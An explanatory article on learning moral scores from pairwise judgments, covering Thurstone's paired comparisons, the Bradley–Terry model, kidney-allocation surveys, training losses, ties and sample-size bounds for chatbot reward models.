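# Learning to Score Which Option Is More Moral from Pairwise Judgments

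## What does it mean to learn a moral score from pairs of options?

Learning a moral score from pairwise judgments is a way of measuring moral opinion. People look at two options at a time and pick the one they think is morally better. A computer program then searches for a rule that gives each option a number, so that the option people preferred usually gets the higher one. An early use of the method, in the 1920s, placed crimes on a scale of seriousness. Researchers have since applied it to organ allocation and self-driving cars, and chatbot developers use a version of it to rank answers.

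Two patients need a kidney, and only one kidney is available. One patient is 30 years old and had five alcoholic drinks a day before the diagnosis. The other is 70 and had one a month. Neither has any other major health problem. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 289 people recruited online to choose between these two patients, and between every other pair drawn from eight such profiles (young or old, light or heavy drinker, otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission). Each person judged 28 pairs, which produced 8,092 choices in total. From these the researchers estimated one score per profile. They fixed the highest score, that of the young, healthy light drinker, at 1. The young heavy drinker got 0.103 and the old light drinker 0.070.

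The scores were then used in a simulated kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors. An algorithm looked for the set of trades that would give the most transplants. When several sets tied, it used the scores to choose among them. Patients with the highest-scoring profile were matched nearly twice as often as patients with the lowest-scoring one.

Here, an *option* is anything the judge compares, such as a patient, an act, an outcome or a chatbot's answer. A *pairwise label* records which of two options a judge preferred. A *scoring function* takes a description of one option and returns a number, with higher numbers meaning morally better. It scores each option separately, and the scores are compared only afterwards, so they cannot form a cycle even when the labels do (A over B, B over C, C over A).

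A program has to turn a description into numbers before it can score it. The list of numbers a model uses to represent an option is the option's *embedding*. For the kidney patients, three numbers would be enough, one each for age, drinking and cancer. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) uses feature lists like this. It subtracts one option's features from the other's and fits a weight for each feature, so an option's score is a weighted sum of its features. A language model converts a written story into a long list of numbers, without anyone listing features by hand, and the scoring function takes that list as input.

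Freedman and colleagues estimated their scores in two ways, once with a separate number for each of the eight patient profiles and once as a weighted sum of the three attributes. The separate numbers don't provide a score for a patient with a new profile. The weighted sum is a function of the patient's description, so it gives a score for any patient, whether or not that score makes sense.

To test the function, researchers fit it on *training pairs* and then count how often it gives the preferred option the higher score in other labelled pairs, the *held-out pairs*. The test is harder when the held-out pairs contain options that did not appear in training. If all eight kidney profiles occur in training, a held-out pair is only a new combination of patients from the training pairs. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020), a collection of moral judgments on anecdotes from the internet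 forum Reddit, uses a harder test, with pairs built from acts in anecdotes reserved for testing.

### Why researchers ask for comparisons and not grades

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Benefits of Diversity* that a rating often takes a single click, while a comparison makes the judge hold two things in mind at once. But people use rating scales differently, as Wang and Shah (2018) illustrate in the title of *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*. One judge's 7 out of 10 may express the same opinion as another's 4, so averaging the two mixes judges' opinions of the options with their different uses of the scale.

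Comparisons avoid this problem. Suppose a judge has an opinion $u(x)$ of each option but reports the grade $h(u(x))$, where $h$ is that judge's way of using the scale. If $h$ is increasing, then $h(u(x)) > h(u(y))$ exactly when $u(x) > u(y)$, so $h$ changes the grades without changing which of two options the judge rates higher.

The other reason to use comparisons is that they help with close cases. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) uses them partly because a coarse numerical scale makes it hard to label scenarios that are about equally good. The problem is worse at the ends of the scale, where two options that both get the maximum score are indistinguishable however much the judge prefers one. Fageot and colleagues give the example of climate change talks. Anyone can grade a denialist's talk as harmful and an expert's as reliable, but it takes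 thought to decide which of two good explainers deserves more recommendations, and a comparison requires the judge to make that decision.

Fageot and colleagues say that most published work favours comparisons, and Wang and Shah are the only exception they know. They propose collecting both kinds of judgment. In their simulations with a fixed budget, a mixture beat either kind alone when the priority was ordering the best options correctly. Comparisons also do not eliminate inconsistency within one judge. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), people who saw some of the same kidney-allocation pairs in several sessions did not always give the same answers.

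### What a comparison leaves out

A pairwise label records which option is better but not by how much. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two chatbots answering three prompts. The first avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units to the user. The second has better spelling and style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. The second chatbot wins two of the three comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training procedure that uses only such labels can always find the model the developer would prefer, because the same labels can be consistent with either model being better.

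The usual reply, that disagreement among judges reveals the size of a difference, holds only when judges disagree. If nearly everyone prefers A to B but barely half prefer B to C, the first difference is presumably larger. But nearly everyone would choose an answer without a medical error over one with it, and nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over one with it, so the two differences appear equally large. Most datasets also have only one label for each pair, so there is no proportion to measure. A scoring function can partly make up for the missing labels by pooling those from similar pairs, but pooling doesn't help when nearly everyone agrees. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked their labellers how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected over 25,000 such judgments, and the labellers reported that each took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer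 than a plain choice.

The same caution applies to the kidney scores. The top profile's score is more than four times the second's (1 against 0.236), but Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not mean saving the first patient is four times as important. For a related reason, they used the scores only to break ties. No participant had compared, for example, two patients of one profile with three of another, so the data gave no basis for weighing the number of patients against their profiles.

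A comparison also doesn't show whether either option is acceptable. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, had students compare nineteen offences, from vagrancy to homicide. Vagrancy came out as the least serious, so Thurstone placed it at zero on his scale, but the comparisons could not show whether it deserved any blame at all. Nor does the lowest score in the kidney survey make a transplant unacceptable, since that patient still needs one. Ratings can help locate the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. Fageot and colleagues treat a rating as a comparison between the option and an imaginary one exactly between favourable and unfavourable, and they estimate where that imaginary option lies on the scale.

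Sometimes a judge cannot decide between the two options. Thurstone told his students to underline one offence in each pair even if they had to guess, and many later surveys also force a choice. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish two states that a forced choice hides. A person choosing between saving a thousand people and saving their own mother may be torn between two weighty priorities, while a person choosing between saving an old sandwich and saving a plastic bag does not care. A forced choice produces an ordinary label in both cases. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) studies indecision directly, again with kidney patients. Flanigan and Si add that some moral concerns apply to a whole policy. For example, a person may not want a decision rule to concentrate its harms on protected groups, but a single pair cannot show whether the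 rule does this.

### Which question the judge answered

Thurstone wrote in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that the first requirement is to specify what the judge is to compare. Moral datasets differ on this more than their shared format suggests. Lourie and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two acts is less ethical. In one pair, all five workers thought it less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which presents the model Delphi, reuses these pairs but reverses the labels, so the task is to pick the more morally acceptable act.

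For the part of their dataset that covers utilitarianism, the theory that only well-being matters in itself, Hendrycks and colleagues instead had workers rank scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. For example, eating an apple that turns out sour ranks above eating a laundry detergent capsule. This is a reasonable starting point for a utilitarian, but a score trained on these rankings measures pleasantness for only one person. It could favor keeping the extra change a cashier handed over by mistake, since that may well be more pleasant than walking back to return it.

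Other surveys ask about people. The Moral Machine, an online experiment on self-driving cars, asks which of two groups the car should protect when it cannot avoid an accident. The kidney surveys ask who should receive the organ. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) gives language models descriptions of two people's past acts and asks which person is morally better. These questions can also have different answers. A patient can have the stronger claim to a kidney without being the better person, and the kidney survey did not ask about character, though the information about drinking may have led some participants to judge it anyway. For chatbots, the question is usually just which response is better, and "better" may cover accuracy, tone and harmlessness in unstated proportions.

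The meaning of a score therefore depends on the question people were asked when they labeled the pairs, and the number alone doesn't show what that question was. The score also depends on who answered. Thurstone noted that he measured seriousness as people judged it, and that a group's judgments might be quite wrong by some other standard. This also applies to every later score trained on human labels.

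### From crimes and chess to neural networks

Thurstone wanted to apply to social values the methods psychologists used to measure how heavy a weight feels or how bright a light looks. He had 266 students at the University of Chicago judge which offence was more serious in each of the 171 pairs of his nineteen offences. He then turned the proportions into distances, placing two offences further apart when the vote was more lopsided. The distances were fairly consistent with one another. From the scale he calculated that 83 percent of the students should call seduction worse than forgery, and 82 percent had done so. But a scale that gives each offence a single number can disagree with a direct comparison. In the direct vote, 56 percent judged homicide more serious than rape, yet the scale ranked rape as more serious because its position also depended on how it compared with the other seventeen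 offences. Thurstone allowed that the discrepancy might just be noise.

At almost the same time, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised a way to rate chess players from tournaments in which not everyone plays everyone. His model gives each player a strength, and a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952, possibly without knowing of Zermelo's paper, as Glickman recounts in *Introductory note to 1928*, and it is now called the Bradley-Terry model. Elo chess ratings are also based on it.

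In all this work each crime or player had its own number, estimated from its own comparisons. A search engine cannot work that way, because it must rank pages that no judge has seen. In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) still compared two scores, but they used a neural network to compute each score from a description, which consisted of 569 features of a web page and a query. They trained the network on pairs, which they derived from grades of 1 to 5. The network then scored items one at a time, because running it on every pair would have been too slow. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this method for their own training, which uses written scenarios instead of web pages.

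Meanwhile, the amount of moral data had grown greatly. The Moral Machine gathered 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, according to *AllotNet* (2026), which models moral choices about humanitarian aid. *AllotNet* calls learning from pairwise preferences "now routine". In chatbot training, the scoring function is called a *reward model* because developers use its score as the reward when training or selecting another model's behaviour.

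### The Bradley–Terry model

Most of these systems share one assumption about how scores relate to choices. The *Bradley–Terry model* holds that the chance of a judge preferring option $a$ to option $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores, and that it follows an S-shaped curve called the logistic function:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(a) - s(b))}}$$

Here $s(a)$ and $s(b)$ are the two scores. Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent. A lead of 1 gives about 73 percent and a lead of 3 about 95 percent, so the curve flattens as the gap between the scores grows. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions. Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' labels probable.

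Freedman and colleagues, like Zermelo, used positive strengths, and the logarithms of the strengths they gave the kidney patients are scores that fit this formula. The 30-year-old heavy drinker has a strength of 0.103, whose logarithm is about −2.27, and the 70-year-old light drinker has a strength of 0.070, whose logarithm is about −2.66. The difference of 0.39 corresponds to a 60 percent chance that a judge picks the younger patient. The chance that a judge picks the best of the eight profiles over the worst is above 99 percent under the model.

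A scoring function learned in this way should predict how people judge pairs held out of training. It should also behave sensibly on options nobody has labeled, which held-out pairs do little to test. The kidney survey described patients aged 30 and 70 but none in between, so a flexible enough function could match every answer in the survey and still rank a 50-year-old patient below both.

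## How does training turn judgments into scores, and what do the numbers mean?

The Bradley–Terry model uses scores to calculate the probability of each label. Training starts with the labels people gave and finds scores that make those labels probable.

### From labels to a loss

Suppose there are $n$ labelled pairs, and the judge in pair $i$ preferred $a_i$ to $b_i$. Write $g_i = s(a_i) - s(b_i)$ for the score gap and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the logistic function. If the labels are independent of one another once the scores are known, the probability of the whole set is a product, which statisticians call the likelihood:

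$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(g_i)$$

A product of thousands of numbers below 1 is too small for a computer to handle well. Taking the logarithm turns it into a sum, and changing the sign makes smaller values better:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log \sigma(g_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-g_i}\right)$$

Each term is the *pairwise logistic loss* of one pair. It is 0.693 when the two scores are equal and close to zero when the preferred option scores much higher. When the preferred option scores much lower, the loss grows almost linearly with the gap between the scores.

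To reduce the loss, the program needs its gradient, the rate at which it changes with each score. Let $p = \sigma(g)$ be the probability that the model gives to the observed label. Then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s(a)} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s(b)} = 1-p$$

A gradient descent step raises the preferred option's score and lowers the rejected option's score by the same amount. That amount is proportional to the probability the model gave to the opposite label, so the scores barely change when the model had already predicted the correct label with 99 percent probability.

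If the preferred option in a pair scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5, the gap is −0.3, so the observed label has probability 0.426 and the loss is 0.854. The gradient for each score has size 1 − 0.426 = 0.574, so a step of size 1 moves the preferred option up to 0.774 and the rejected one down to −0.074. This raises the probability to 0.700 and lowers the loss to 0.356. A second step would move each score by only 0.300. Real training uses much smaller steps and averages the gradient over many pairs, because a large step that improves the fit to one pair can worsen the fit to others.

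### The same network scores both options

In that example each option had its own number, which the program could change directly. A scoring function computes the number from a description, so the program can change only the function's weights. It runs the function on the description of $a$, runs the same function with the same weights on $b$, and subtracts. With $\theta$ for the weights, the gradient becomes

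$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = -(1-p)\left(\nabla_\theta\, s(a) - \nabla_\theta\, s(b)\right)$$

Each kidney patient from the previous section can be described by three features, worth 1 or 0, for being young, a light drinker and free of cancer. All three weights start at zero. A judge prefers a young heavy drinker to an old light drinker, a choice to which the model initially gives a probability of 50 percent. A training step of size 1 adds 0.5 to the weight for youth and subtracts 0.5 from the weight for light drinking. The weight for being free of cancer stays at zero because neither patient has cancer. The model now gives the judge's choice a probability of 73 percent.

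But the model now also gives a heavy drinker a 62 percent chance of being chosen over a light drinker of the same age. Under the scores that Freedman and colleagues estimated, the light drinker is chosen about 91 percent of the time when both patients are young. One label has changed the predictions for pairs it doesn't cover, and correcting them requires other labels.

Because the same weights score both options, swapping the options reverses the sign of the gap between their scores. The predicted chances of "a over b" and "b over a" therefore always add up to 1. A network that read both descriptions at once would not guarantee this and might favour whichever came first.

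Shared weights also let a model learn from few comparisons per option. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast two uses of the Bradley–Terry model in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. A public leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, which is enough to estimate a separate number for each chatbot. Reward-model training typically compares each answer only once, so $N$ answers come with $N/2$ comparisons, whereas estimating a separate number for each answer would take at least on the order of $N \log N$. A reward model can work with fewer because it scores answers from their embeddings, so a label about one answer also shifts the scores of others with similar embeddings. When the score is a weighted sum of features, as in the kidney example, training is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features.

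### What a score gap measures

Adding a constant to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary and a negative score doesn't mean that an option is wrong. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) objects to Bradley–Terry reward models partly because such scores give developers no trustworthy threshold for accepting an answer. Its alternative predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, and some of its training data are also labeled good, normal or bad.

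The scores may have a separate arbitrary constant for each prompt. Chatbot labels usually compare two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt, and nothing to the scores for another, leaves the loss unchanged. The same is true of moral dilemmas if judges only compare options within a dilemma. A network will still score options from different dilemmas, and the scores will look comparable, but no judge has compared those options. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to the same prompt. They also show that, under fairly general assumptions, answers to different prompts differ more in score on average, which makes the labels more accurate.

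The scale of the scores is less arbitrary, because doubling every score changes the predictions and so how well they fit the labels. But the size of a unit depends on the noise in the labels. In one derivation that Sun and colleagues give, every option has a fixed true value, each judge adds a personal bias to each option, and the judge picks the option with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. If the biases are twice as spread out, the same true values produce more evenly split labels, and the fitted gaps between scores are half as large. An option that leads by one point is predicted to be picked 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a tie, however large or small the moral difference is.

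The gap between two scores therefore measures how predictable the label is. If 99 percent of people think it better to hand back a dropped glove than to step over it, the gap is 4.6. A choice between saving one's own child and saving five strangers might split people evenly, giving a gap of zero, though far more is at stake. Careless labelling also shrinks gaps. If 90 percent of judges prefer one option, the gap is 2.2. If the same judges hold the same views but click at random half the time, the proportion choosing that option falls to 70 percent and the gap to 0.85.

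The gap between two scores also doesn't show where the noise comes from. Sun and colleagues note that the same formula follows if the judging is random and the judges have no fixed biases. A probability of 75 percent could mean that every judge picks the first option three times out of four, or that three quarters of the judges always pick it and the rest always pick the other.

Large gaps are also hard to measure because a few mistaken labels can change them a lot. Moving a prediction from 50 to 51 percent changes the gap by 0.04, while moving it from 98 to 99 percent changes it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's gaps converge to the true ones as the number of labels grows, provided the Bradley–Terry model holds and the true score is smooth enough. Their error bound gets worse as preferences approach certainty, and they conclude that the compared options should be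 fairly close in score.

### Why scores can grow without limit

If a function already scores the preferred option higher in every training pair, doubling all its scores doubles every gap, moves every predicted probability closer to 1, and lowers the loss. For a pair with a gap of 1, the loss is 0.313; at 2 it is 0.127, at 4 it is 0.018, and at 8 it is 0.0003. Each doubling lowers the loss further but never to zero, so no finite set of scores minimizes it, and training can keep enlarging the scores for as long as it runs.

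This happens easily. When each pair has only one label, no pair has conflicting labels, and a large network can often fit every label. If each option has its own score, a single option that wins all its comparisons is enough, because its score will keep rising for as long as training continues. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, prove the corresponding result for labels that also record how strongly the judge preferred an option, and they observed the runaway growth in training.

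The usual remedy is a form of regularisation, a quadratic penalty:

$$L + \lambda \sum_x s(x)^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large scores. As the gap between two scores widens, the logistic loss falls more and more slowly while the penalty rises faster and faster, so their sum is smallest at a finite gap. For two options and one label, that gap $g$ satisfies $1 - \sigma(g) = \lambda g$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the gap is 1.63 and the predicted probability is 84 percent. With $\lambda = 0.01$, they are 3.36 and 97 percent. The penalty also removes the arbitrary constant that could be added to every score, because the penalty is smallest when the scores average zero.

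But now the gap depends on $\lambda$, which the developer chose, and on how many people answered. If ten judges give the same label and $\lambda$ stays at 0.1, the gap is 3.36, about twice what a single judge's label produces. The larger gap makes sense as a measure of confidence, since ten matching labels are better evidence than one, but it is a poor reason to call the difference between the options twice as important. Developers often penalise the squares of the network's weights instead of the scores, or stop training early, and both affect the gaps in much the same way. A later section covers other penalties, which tie the scores of similar options together.

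### Other losses for other kinds of label

The logistic loss suits labels that record only which option was chosen, and it gives probabilities. The main alternatives make different assumptions about the noise or use labels that record more than the choice.

| Loss | Formula for a pair with gap $g$ | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $-\log \sigma(g)$ | Plain labels, with probabilities wanted |
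| Normal (Thurstone) | $-\log \Phi(g)$ | Psychological scaling with normally distributed noise |
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1-g)$ | Only the order of the options matters |
| Margin | $-\log \sigma(g - m)$ | Judges also reported how much better the option was |
| Soft label | $-q\log\sigma(g) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-g)$ | Several judges labelled the pair, and a share $q$ preferred the first option |
| Threshold | $-\log\left[\sigma(\zeta_k - g) - \sigma(\zeta_{k-1} - g)\right]$ | Judges chose among ordered grades, possibly including a tie |

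Thurstone's model replaces the logistic function with $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution. The two curves have nearly the same shape, and Sun and colleagues say the logistic one prevailed because it fits better and is easier to compute. The models differ most on labels that contradict a large score gap. Under the logistic loss, the gradient from such a label never exceeds 1, whereas under the normal loss it keeps growing with the gap, so one mistaken judgment can distort the scores more.

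The hinge loss stops pushing a pair's scores apart once the gap between them reaches 1, which keeps the gap from growing without limit. The gap also doesn't reflect the size of the majority. Whether 51 percent or 99 percent of judges prefer the first option, the gap that minimises the average hinge loss is 1. With the logistic loss, it would be 0.04 at 51 percent and 4.6 at 99 percent.

If the scores are only for picking the best option, they may not need to give probabilities. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether an option won its comparison, without taking the other option into account, and using the classifier's output as the score. This works best when options are paired at random, because an option compared only with bad ones will look better than it is.

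Soft labels are the natural choice when several people judge each pair. If four of five judges prefer the first option, $q$ is 0.8 and the loss is smallest at a score gap of 1.39. This loss is the same, up to a constant factor, as the sum of the logistic losses for the five separate labels. Some developers instead assign $q$ by hand, for example 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better", so the loss is smallest at gaps of 2.94 and 0.62.

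A margin has a similar effect. For its Llama 2 chatbot, Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades of preference, so a "significantly better" pair with a gap of 3 has the same loss as a "negligibly better" pair with a gap of 0. Afsharrad and colleagues object that these numbers don't follow from any account of how judges choose a grade. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) set margins without grades in *ChARM*, a reward model for chatbots that play characters. Their margin depends on how much more probability the model itself assigns to the wording of the preferred answer than to that of the rejected one. They report a 13 percent improvement over the plain Bradley–Terry model in ranking answers. Setting margins this way would be risky for moral judgments, since a sentence with probable wording can describe a terrible act. Whitfill and Slocum make a related objection to two other methods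 that adjust for strength of preference. Both take the strength from a reward model trained on plain labels, which don't record it.

Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate from the data where one grade ends and the next begins. For example, with three grades (worse, tie, better) and thresholds at −1 and 1, a score gap of zero gives a 46 percent chance of a tie. A gap of 2 gives a 73 percent chance of "better", 22 percent of a tie and 5 percent of "worse". Training adjusts the thresholds together with the scores. The researchers used datasets with seven grades and compared their method with margins, soft labels and weighted losses. The version with symmetric thresholds had the best average in 7 of 12 combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the exact grade 30 percent of the time and came within one grade 73 percent of the time. When the researchers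 added thresholds to the other models after training, those models predicted the exact grade at most 16 percent of the time and came within one grade at most 49 percent of the time.

When the new model ordered a pair wrongly, the reported gap between the two scores averaged 0.50, against 3.83 for a plain Bradley–Terry model. Some of that improvement may only reflect a change of scale, because the new method penalises large thresholds, which also keeps its scores small. A fair comparison would first put the two models on the same scale.

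*EmoPrefer* (2025) ranks AI models with a formula that gives each competitor a positive strength $\theta$ and makes the chance of a tie $\beta/(\theta_i + \theta_j + \beta)$. With $\beta$ fixed, two equally strong competitors tie less often than two equally weak ones, which is an odd assumption for moral choices. It also means that adding a constant to every score changes the predictions. The threshold loss avoids this because it depends only on the gap between scores. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, notes that the standard loss, which leaves ties out, often gives tied pairs sizeable gaps, and that a loss with an explicit tie outcome brings those gaps close to zero. None of these methods can be used to determine whether a judge who chose "tie" was torn or indifferent.

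Other projects record the strength of a preference on a finer scale, or infer it without asking the judge. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) describe *Tournesol*, a platform where volunteers compare videos by moving a slider from 0 to 100 and can rate their confidence from 0 to 3. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the time a judge takes, since quick choices tend to be clear ones. Because some people are faster than others, the method ranks response times only within a group, such as one judge's answers, and trains the model to give faster choices larger score gaps. It matched the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy with 61 to 83 percent of the data, though the response times in those tests were simulated. A fast moral choice may reflect a habit or a short description as much as a strong conviction.

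### When no set of scores fits

The Bradley–Terry model's predictions can be checked with just three options. Suppose A beats B 75 percent of the time and B beats C 75 percent of the time, so the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. Score gaps add, which means odds multiply, so the model predicts that A beats C at 9 to 1, or 90 percent of the time. Thurstone's normal model predicts 91 percent, which is too close for this test to distinguish the two models easily. Their predictions differ much more over a chain of five such steps, where the lowest option would beat the highest once in 244 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and once in about 2,700 under Thurstone's model.

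Moral choices can fail the test even when no one is confused. If two patients are identical except that one has one drink a month and the other has two, perhaps 95 percent of people would choose the lighter drinker. If people split evenly between the lighter drinker and a third patient, who is older but has young children, the model predicts that only 5 percent would choose the heavier drinker over the third patient. More likely the split would still be close to even, because one drink a month hardly matters compared with age and children. The 95 percent reflected how easy the first comparison was, which a single number per patient cannot represent.

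Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* exactly when scores can fit. Let $P(y, y')$ be the probability that a random record in the data shows $y$ as the winner and $y'$ as the loser. Bradley–Terry scores exist if and only if there is a positive function $h$ with

$$\frac{P(y, y')}{P(y', y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}$$

for every pair that the data compare, and the score is then $\log h(y)$. The multiplying odds in the chain follow from this condition.

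Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of producing data that always follows the Bradley–Terry model. The winner is drawn from one distribution and the loser, independently, from another. An option's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its share among winners to its share among losers, so an option that makes up 6 percent of the winners and 2 percent of the losers scores $\log 3$, or 1.10. Conversely, any preferences that follow the model could have come from such a process. Developers can make the winners and losers independent by generating "good" and "bad" answers separately. Writing the good answer by editing the bad one makes them dependent, which Pukdee and colleagues treat as a sign that the model may not fit, although the preferences might still follow it. Contrast pairs, in which two descriptions differ by a few words but deserve different moral judgments, have the same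 dependence.

Training produces scores even when none fit. To say which ones, Pukdee and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much worse a predicted probability $q$ does than the true probability $\omega$:

$$D(\omega \,\|\, q) = \omega \log\frac{\omega}{q} + (1-\omega)\log\frac{1-\omega}{1-q}$$

The KL divergence between the true probability $\omega$ and the model's prediction $q$ is the extra loss per label from predicting $q$, and it is zero only when $q = \omega$. If the true figure is 75 percent, predicting 60 percent adds 0.050 to the loss and predicting 90 percent adds 0.092, so overconfidence is the worse mistake here. The expected pairwise logistic loss provably equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between the true preferences and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often the data include it. Minimising the loss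 therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest average divergence from the true preferences. Mathematicians call this a projection, by analogy with dropping a perpendicular from a point to a line.

When the model can't fit the judgments exactly, its scores depend partly on how often the survey includes each pair. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 75 percent of the time, and all three pairs are equally common. The best-fitting scores have a gap of 0.76 between neighbours and predict win rates of 68, 68 and 82 percent. None of the three is right, but each option's predicted total of wins matches its actual total. If the survey instead includes the pair A and C ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the gap drops to 0.58 and the predictions become 64, 64 and 76 percent, even though opinions haven't changed.

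Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection on artificial data with 16 items. One version of the data followed the Bradley–Terry model, and the other added small cycles that left the closest Bradley–Terry scores unchanged. With 131,072 labelled pairs, the learned scores came close to those target scores in both versions, with typical errors of 0.10 without the cycles and 0.07 with them. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points without the cycles and 6.6 with them. Scores can therefore converge even when the model is wrong. Comparing predicted probabilities with actual proportions can reveal the problem, but this requires several labels for at least some pairs. A later section covers cycles and disagreement in moral data.

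### How many comparisons does it take?

Even when the model fits, the scores are estimated from a limited number of labels. Pukdee and colleagues observe that the learned scores order a pair correctly whenever the error in the gap between the two scores is smaller than the true gap, which they call a margin. Pairs with large margins can therefore be ordered correctly despite quite large errors.

The size of the errors depends on how well the comparisons connect the options. Suppose a survey never compares a young patient with an old one. Two scoring functions could then agree on every training pair and give age completely different weights, and more labels of the same kind would never show which is right. The *connectivity* of a dataset measures how close it comes to this situation:

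$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f,\,h} \frac{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta h)^2 \text{ over training pairs}}{\text{variance of } f - h \text{ over test options}}$$

Here $f$ and $h$ are any two scoring functions the method could have learned, and $\Delta f$ and $\Delta h$ are the gaps between the scores they give the two options in a pair. The formula's value is set by the two functions that differ least in training relative to how much they differ on the test options. A value of zero means that functions can differ on the test options without differing in training.

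If every option has its own score, connectivity depends only on which pairs the survey compares. For the eight kidney profiles, connectivity is 2.29 if the survey covers all 28 pairs equally, but 0.17 if the profiles are arranged in a line and each is compared only with its neighbours.

The first bound concerns the error in the gaps. If the true score is among the functions the method can learn, and no score exceeds $B$ in size, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average squared error on test pairs is at most a constant times

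$$\frac{1}{\lambda_{\text{conn}}} \cdot \frac{1}{c_B}\left(\hat{R} + M_B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

$\hat{R}$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the functions could fit random coin flips, so it is larger for more flexible functions. $M_B$ is the largest possible loss on one pair. For the same number of labels, the lined-up kidney survey's bound is 13 times as large as the full survey's. The constant $c_B = \sigma(2B)(1-\sigma(2B))$ reflects how hard it is to measure large gaps. It is 0.105 when scores stay within 1 of zero and 0.0025 when they stay within 3, so the bound is more than 40 times as large in the second case.

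The second bound turns this into accuracy, the share of test pairs that the learned scores put in the same order as the true scores:

$$\text{accuracy} \ge \max_{k>0}\left[\Pr\left(|g^*| \ge k\right) - \frac{C_n}{k^2 \lambda_{\text{conn}}}\right]$$

Here $g^*$ is the true gap, and $C_n$ collects the terms that shrink as labels accumulate. Suppose 90 percent of test pairs have a true gap of at least 0.5, and $C_n/\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ is 0.05. Setting $k = 0.5$ then guarantees 70 percent accuracy. Reducing the ratio to a quarter of its value raises the guarantee to 85 percent. That takes either four times the connectivity $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ or, since $C_n$ typically shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, sixteen times as many labels. The constants are unknown and the bounds cover the worst case, so they can't determine how large a survey should be. They do suggest that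 choosing pairs that raise connectivity can greatly reduce the labelling needed.

The experiments on artificial data mostly agree. Spacing the true scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy when labels were few, especially on the closest pairs. The researchers also varied how often the rejected option was good or bad. When it was nearly always terrible or nearly always excellent, connectivity fell sharply and accuracy was poor. But high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, and raising it helped only when the gaps between true scores were already large enough.

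They also trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different chatbot dataset. Each model's score was a weighted sum of the entries in a language model's embedding. They tested all four models on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests to chatbots. Another reward model had labeled these pairs.

| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
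|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus on safety, have the lowest connectivity to the test pairs and the lowest accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that good results need both connectivity and large gaps. Four datasets are weak evidence for that, and the most accurate one, UltraFeedback, had the advantage of coming from the same collection as the test pairs. The connectivity figures are also puzzling, because the measure is by definition 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback's own training pairs score below 0.001, lower than SHP's.

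The learned gaps are also suspect. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 9 to 11 gives the higher-scoring option a more than 99.98 percent chance of being judged more moral, but these models ordered only 74 to 82 percent of the test pairs correctly. With ten thousand labels and an embedding of several thousand numbers, a model can probably fit nearly every training label, and the scores can then keep growing long after the order has stopped improving.

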